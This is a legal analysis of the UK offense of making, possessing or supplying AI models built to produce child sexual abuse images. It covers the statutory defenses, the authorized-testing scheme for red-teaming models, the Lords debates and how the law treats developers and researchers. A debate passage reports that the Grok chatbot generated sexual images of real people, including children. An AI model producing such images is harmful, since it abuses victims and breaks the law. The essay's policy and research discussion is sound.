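| What the accused must prove | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sent the generator unasked, and the accused did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No defense | Defense | No defense |
| The accused did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a generator | No defense | Defense | Defense |
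| The accused acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Defense | Defense | Defense |
| The accused was acting for the intelligence services, or for the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator | Defense | Defense | Defense |

The word "prove" probably imposes a full legal burden, as in *Williams*. For the offense of deterring someone from reporting child abuse, also in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament expressly imposed only an evidential burden, but it included no such rule here. A court could still reduce the burden, as the House of Lords did in *Lambert* for the drug defense.

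Someone accused of making or adapting a generator has no defense of ignorance. That is fair if "for use" refers to the maker's own purpose, since nobody makes a thing for a purpose without knowing it. But suppose a client pays a freelance engineer to train a model on pictures she never opens, and only the client knows that the model is for abuse images. If the client's purpose is enough, she has adapted a generator and lacks that defense, while a stranger who later downloads the file has it. English courts usually presume that a serious offense requires a guilty mind, so they would probably acquit her, but the wording alone does not guarantee it.

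### When the offense starts

In late August 2026 the government's legislation site still marked all three sections as not in force. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State sets the starting date for England and Wales, Scottish ministers for Scotland, and the Department of Justice for Northern Ireland. Courts have therefore had little or no chance to interpret the wording, so what follows relies on the text.

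### The gap the government wanted to close

It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or distribute AI-generated abuse images, but the models that produced them were legal. The government explained in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that offenders take an off-the-shelf image model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models. Before the Act, a person who had such a model but no images committed no offense by keeping it, although he could use it to produce new images at any time.

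The factsheet relies on figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them. The charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. That percentage implies only about 13 videos in 2024, so it mostly reflects the tiny starting number, but thousands of videos are still a serious problem. More relevant to the new offense, the charity found a web page with links to specialized models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

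The law on images also made it harder for companies to make their models safer. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images means trying to generate them, and a successful attempt creates an illegal image. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies trying to test for this were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk". Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

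### The technology testing defense

Sections 111 and 112 address this problem by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to a list of offenses. The list includes possessing an AI model made for child abuse images and the older offenses of making and possessing the images themselves. It also covers extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made or shared without consent. Testers may investigate whether somebody built a tool to produce such material, and whether an ordinary tool could produce it.

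The Act does not limit who may apply, so an individual researcher could in principle qualify, though ministers clearly had organizations in mind. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament refers to "organisations who have a legitimate need to test".

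According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson promised that the regulations would go through the affirmative procedure, which requires approval by both Houses of Parliament. The Secretary of State can then attach conditions to each authorization, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover costs. The regulations may also make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that authorized testers would be able to check models before release.

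The power to make these testing regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers use it. If they brought the possession offense into force before making the regulations, a charity that keeps generators to study them would have to rely on the crime-prevention defense until the regulations were made. The same problem could arise in Scotland even if UK ministers are careful, because Scottish ministers decide when the offense starts there and the UK government writes the regulations.

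### How the offense would apply to four holders

The offense applies most clearly to an offender with a specialized model. Someone who trains a general image model on abuse images has adapted it for the prohibited use, and someone who buys the result possesses a generator. Neither is likely to have a defense, since the training images or the seller's description would show what the model is for. Prosecutors would not have to find any image that either person had made with it.

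Someone with a general image model commits no offense under section 72, even if the model can produce abuse images. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, told the Lords that Stanford researchers had found abuse images in the datasets used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-source image model. A copy of such a model may be able to produce abuse images, but nobody made it for that use.

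The new offense does not cover a man who has a general model and plans to make abuse images with it. He commits a crime only when he makes an image or attempts to. Since 1953, English law has defined offensive weapons in similar words to the new offense, as articles "made or adapted for use" for causing injury. But that definition also covers a kitchen knife if the person carrying it intends to hurt someone. Parliament could likewise have banned possessing any model with intent to create abuse images, which would have covered the man without affecting owners who have no such intent.

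*A researcher without authorization* is less clearly protected. Suppose a doctoral student downloads a specialized model to build software that recognizes its output. She knows what the model is and asked for it, so only the crime-prevention defense is left. Anyone can use that defense, not only the police, and her project seems to fit it, but she would have to prove her purpose after an arrest. A student who only wanted to learn how such models work would have a weaker case.

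Safety testers who retrain models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, face a further risk. A tester who retrained an image model to see how easily someone could make it produce abuse images might be adapting it for the prohibited use. She could argue that her purpose was measurement, but she would be unwise to run such a test without authorization.

The Act is most lenient toward hosting sites. A company that stores files for its users commits no offense if it did not know that an uploaded file was a generator and promptly removes it on finding out. Because this is an exemption, the wording does not require the company to prove anything, and the exemption applies even if the company had cause to suspect what the file was. A person who downloads the file from the site has to prove that he had no such cause. It is odd to expect more caution from the downloader than from a company with engineers and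 moderators, and because the exemption depends on actual knowledge, the company has little reason to check its files. But the exemption covers only storage. A site that let visitors run the uploaded model on the site's computers might be supplying a generator, and would then need the ordinary defense of ignorance.

### The argument over general-purpose models

The main dispute in Parliament was over the second case, the general model. On 27 November 2025, during the same *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Kidron proposed requiring every online service, including general AI services, to assess the risk of people using it to create abuse images. A company that found a risk would have to agree with Ofcom or the National Crime Agency on steps to reduce it, and could face a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

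Another peer, Baroness Doocey, supported tougher rules on chatbots. She said that Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, believed chatbots do not trigger the existing duties on illegal content because the law does not treat them as having intent. Words that would be illegal from a person could therefore escape regulation when a chatbot produced them.

Hanson replied that Kidron's proposal would put "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on the National Crime Agency and Ofcom. Kidron brought the proposal back on 2 March 2026 with deadlines of two working days to report a risk and 14 days to agree on a remedy. By then Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced sexual images of real people on a large scale. Kidron cited an estimate from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that at least 23,000 of these images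 showed children. She complained that the testing defense gave companies "permission, not obligation" to check their models.

The Conservative spokesman, Lord Davies, shared the aim but asked what standard would apply to risk assessments that companies wrote about themselves. Hanson argued that the duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet services, and announced a separate amendment on chatbots. Kidron answered that officials had told her this amendment would not cover generative models in general. Peers rejected her proposal by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the official record of the vote.

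The final Act took a middle course by letting ministers extend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, a law firm's summary. The power applies to any internet service that can produce such content, which seems wider than the officials had told Kidron. Ministers still decide whether to use it, and because it applies to services, it would not clearly cover an open-weight model that somebody runs at home.

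### The government's assurance to developers

The government wrote in its factsheet that "this offence will not criminalise AI developers" and that it is aimed at offenders who optimize models for abuse images. The statute contains no exemption for developers. A company that trains a general image model is protected because it did not make the model for the prohibited use, and that protection depends on how courts interpret the words "for use".

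They should protect most companies. Section 99 of the Act, on tools for making fake intimate images of adults, is an example of a wider rule. A person who makes or supplies a tool is guilty if a reasonable person would think it was for making such images, unless he took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the subject's consent. The offense does not cover possession. Parliament wrote no reasonable-person test into section 72, which suggests that a maker's actual purpose counts there.

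Both sides in the Lords nevertheless described the offense as narrower than it is. Hanson spoke of models "designed specifically" to generate abuse images, and Kidron of files "deliberately and exclusively created" for that purpose. The text contains neither "specifically" nor "exclusively". If a developer adapts a model for lawful pornography and also, for some customers, for abuse images of children, the model is a generator despite its lawful use. That result is right, but it means a prosecutor need not show that abuse images were the model's main purpose.

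A harder case is a developer who tunes a model for pornography of adults, learns that customers are using it to make images of children, and keeps selling it. He probably commits no offense with the original version, because knowing about a use is different from making a model for it. If he then releases an update that can still make such images, and leaves that ability in place because those customers pay well, a jury might infer that he adapted the update partly for them. English courts can consider a minister's statements to Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, and Hanson's would help the defense.

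### The objections applied

**Remote harm.** Someone who has a generator but has never run it would still have to choose to make an image, so Ashworth's argument about future choices applies to him. But the model's core function is producing abuse images, just as a flamethrower's is burning things, and whoever supplies it is involved in what buyers do with it. Some of the harm may also have already happened. If the maker trained the model on photographs of real abuse, or on pictures of a child who lives next door, keeping it wrongs that child in something like the way that keeping an undeveloped film of the abuse would.

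This reasoning does not extend to a model that produces only drawings of imaginary children. The case for punishing its owner depends on the government's claim, in its factsheet, that such material normalizes abuse. Doocey told the Lords that people who abuse virtual children are much more likely to go on to abuse real ones. Even if that is true, the virtual abuse may not be the cause, since a sexual interest in children may lead people to do both. The Scottish offense is easier to justify on this point because it is limited to images that look like photographs.

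The defense for unrequested files protects people who did nothing to get a generator, provided they delete it within a reasonable time. It is less clear whether it protects someone who downloads a collection of image models, later discovers that one is a generator, and deletes it the same day. He requested the collection and knew for a few hours that he had a generator, but a court could reasonably hold that he never requested the generator itself. People who already had a generator when the Act passed in spring 2026 have had months to delete it before the offense starts.

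**Innocent holders.** Few people are likely to have such a model by mistake, because its name, its description or the forum where somebody posted it will usually show what it is for. Those few would have no defense of ignorance under British gun law, but this Act gives them one. Making them prove it is hard to justify, because a jury that thought a man's story might well be true could still have to convict him of an offense that marks him as a sex offender. If he had only an evidential burden, meaning he had to raise enough evidence of ignorance to put it in issue, prosecutors could still use the description and the forum to disprove a false story.

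**Discretion.** Few harmless people break this law, so police have little room to choose among them in the way New York police did with people carrying folding knives. The charge could still substitute for another one when police search a computer for something else, although a person with a generator will often have illegal images too. For three new offenses involving pornographic images, the Act requires the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, to consent to a case in England and Wales. Section 72 has no such requirement. Adding one would be a simple way to protect researchers, as well as developers in the gray area.

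The strongest objection to the Act as written is that it hinders lawful research. Scotland's new offense of possessing a manual on child abuse, in section 76, allows a defense of legitimate reason, but the generator offense does not. Academics must obtain authorization or fit their work into the crime-prevention defense, and a large AI company will find the fees and conditions easier to bear than a university group will. But there is good reason to keep copies of these models scarce, since each one can produce more images of the same victims, and an authorized laboratory could share its findings without sharing the model. Ministers could answer most of this objection by authorizing university groups, waiving their fees and deciding quickly.

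### Why it is easier to defend than a ban on dangerous capability

People who possess a model made for child abuse images are probably far more likely to misuse it than people who possess a general-purpose model. In the earlier formula for weighing a ban, suppose again that the ban stops half of all misuse and costs each innocent holder $600. If one holder in 10,000 would misuse the model, the ban is worth its cost only if the average misuser would do at least about $12 million of harm. If nine in ten would misuse it, the threshold is about $133. Money is a crude measure of the harm to an abused child, but nobody would put that harm below $133.

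Innocent holders also lose less under this offense than security teams or biologists would under a ban on general capability. The only lawful work that requires a model built to produce abuse images is detection, testing and research, which an authorization scheme can cover.

The offense is also easier to prove than a breach of a capability limit. Prosecutors can show that a model is a generator from its training images, messages between buyer and seller, and the file name. To show that a general model exceeds a capability limit, they would have to rely on test results, which vary with the test setup. A developer also knows what it built a model for, even when it does not know everything the model can do.

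These advantages depend on the words "made or adapted for use". Lord Russell, who supported Kidron, called the specialized models "the tip of the iceberg" and said that other models were doing the damage. The Grok figures support him, at least for that episode. But if Parliament replaced those words with "capable of", it would make a suspect of everyone who has an open image model that could produce such a picture, including illustrators and hobbyists who would never make one. For general models, Kidron's proposed duty on companies was the better approach, because it would have required them to look for the danger without making it a crime to own the model.
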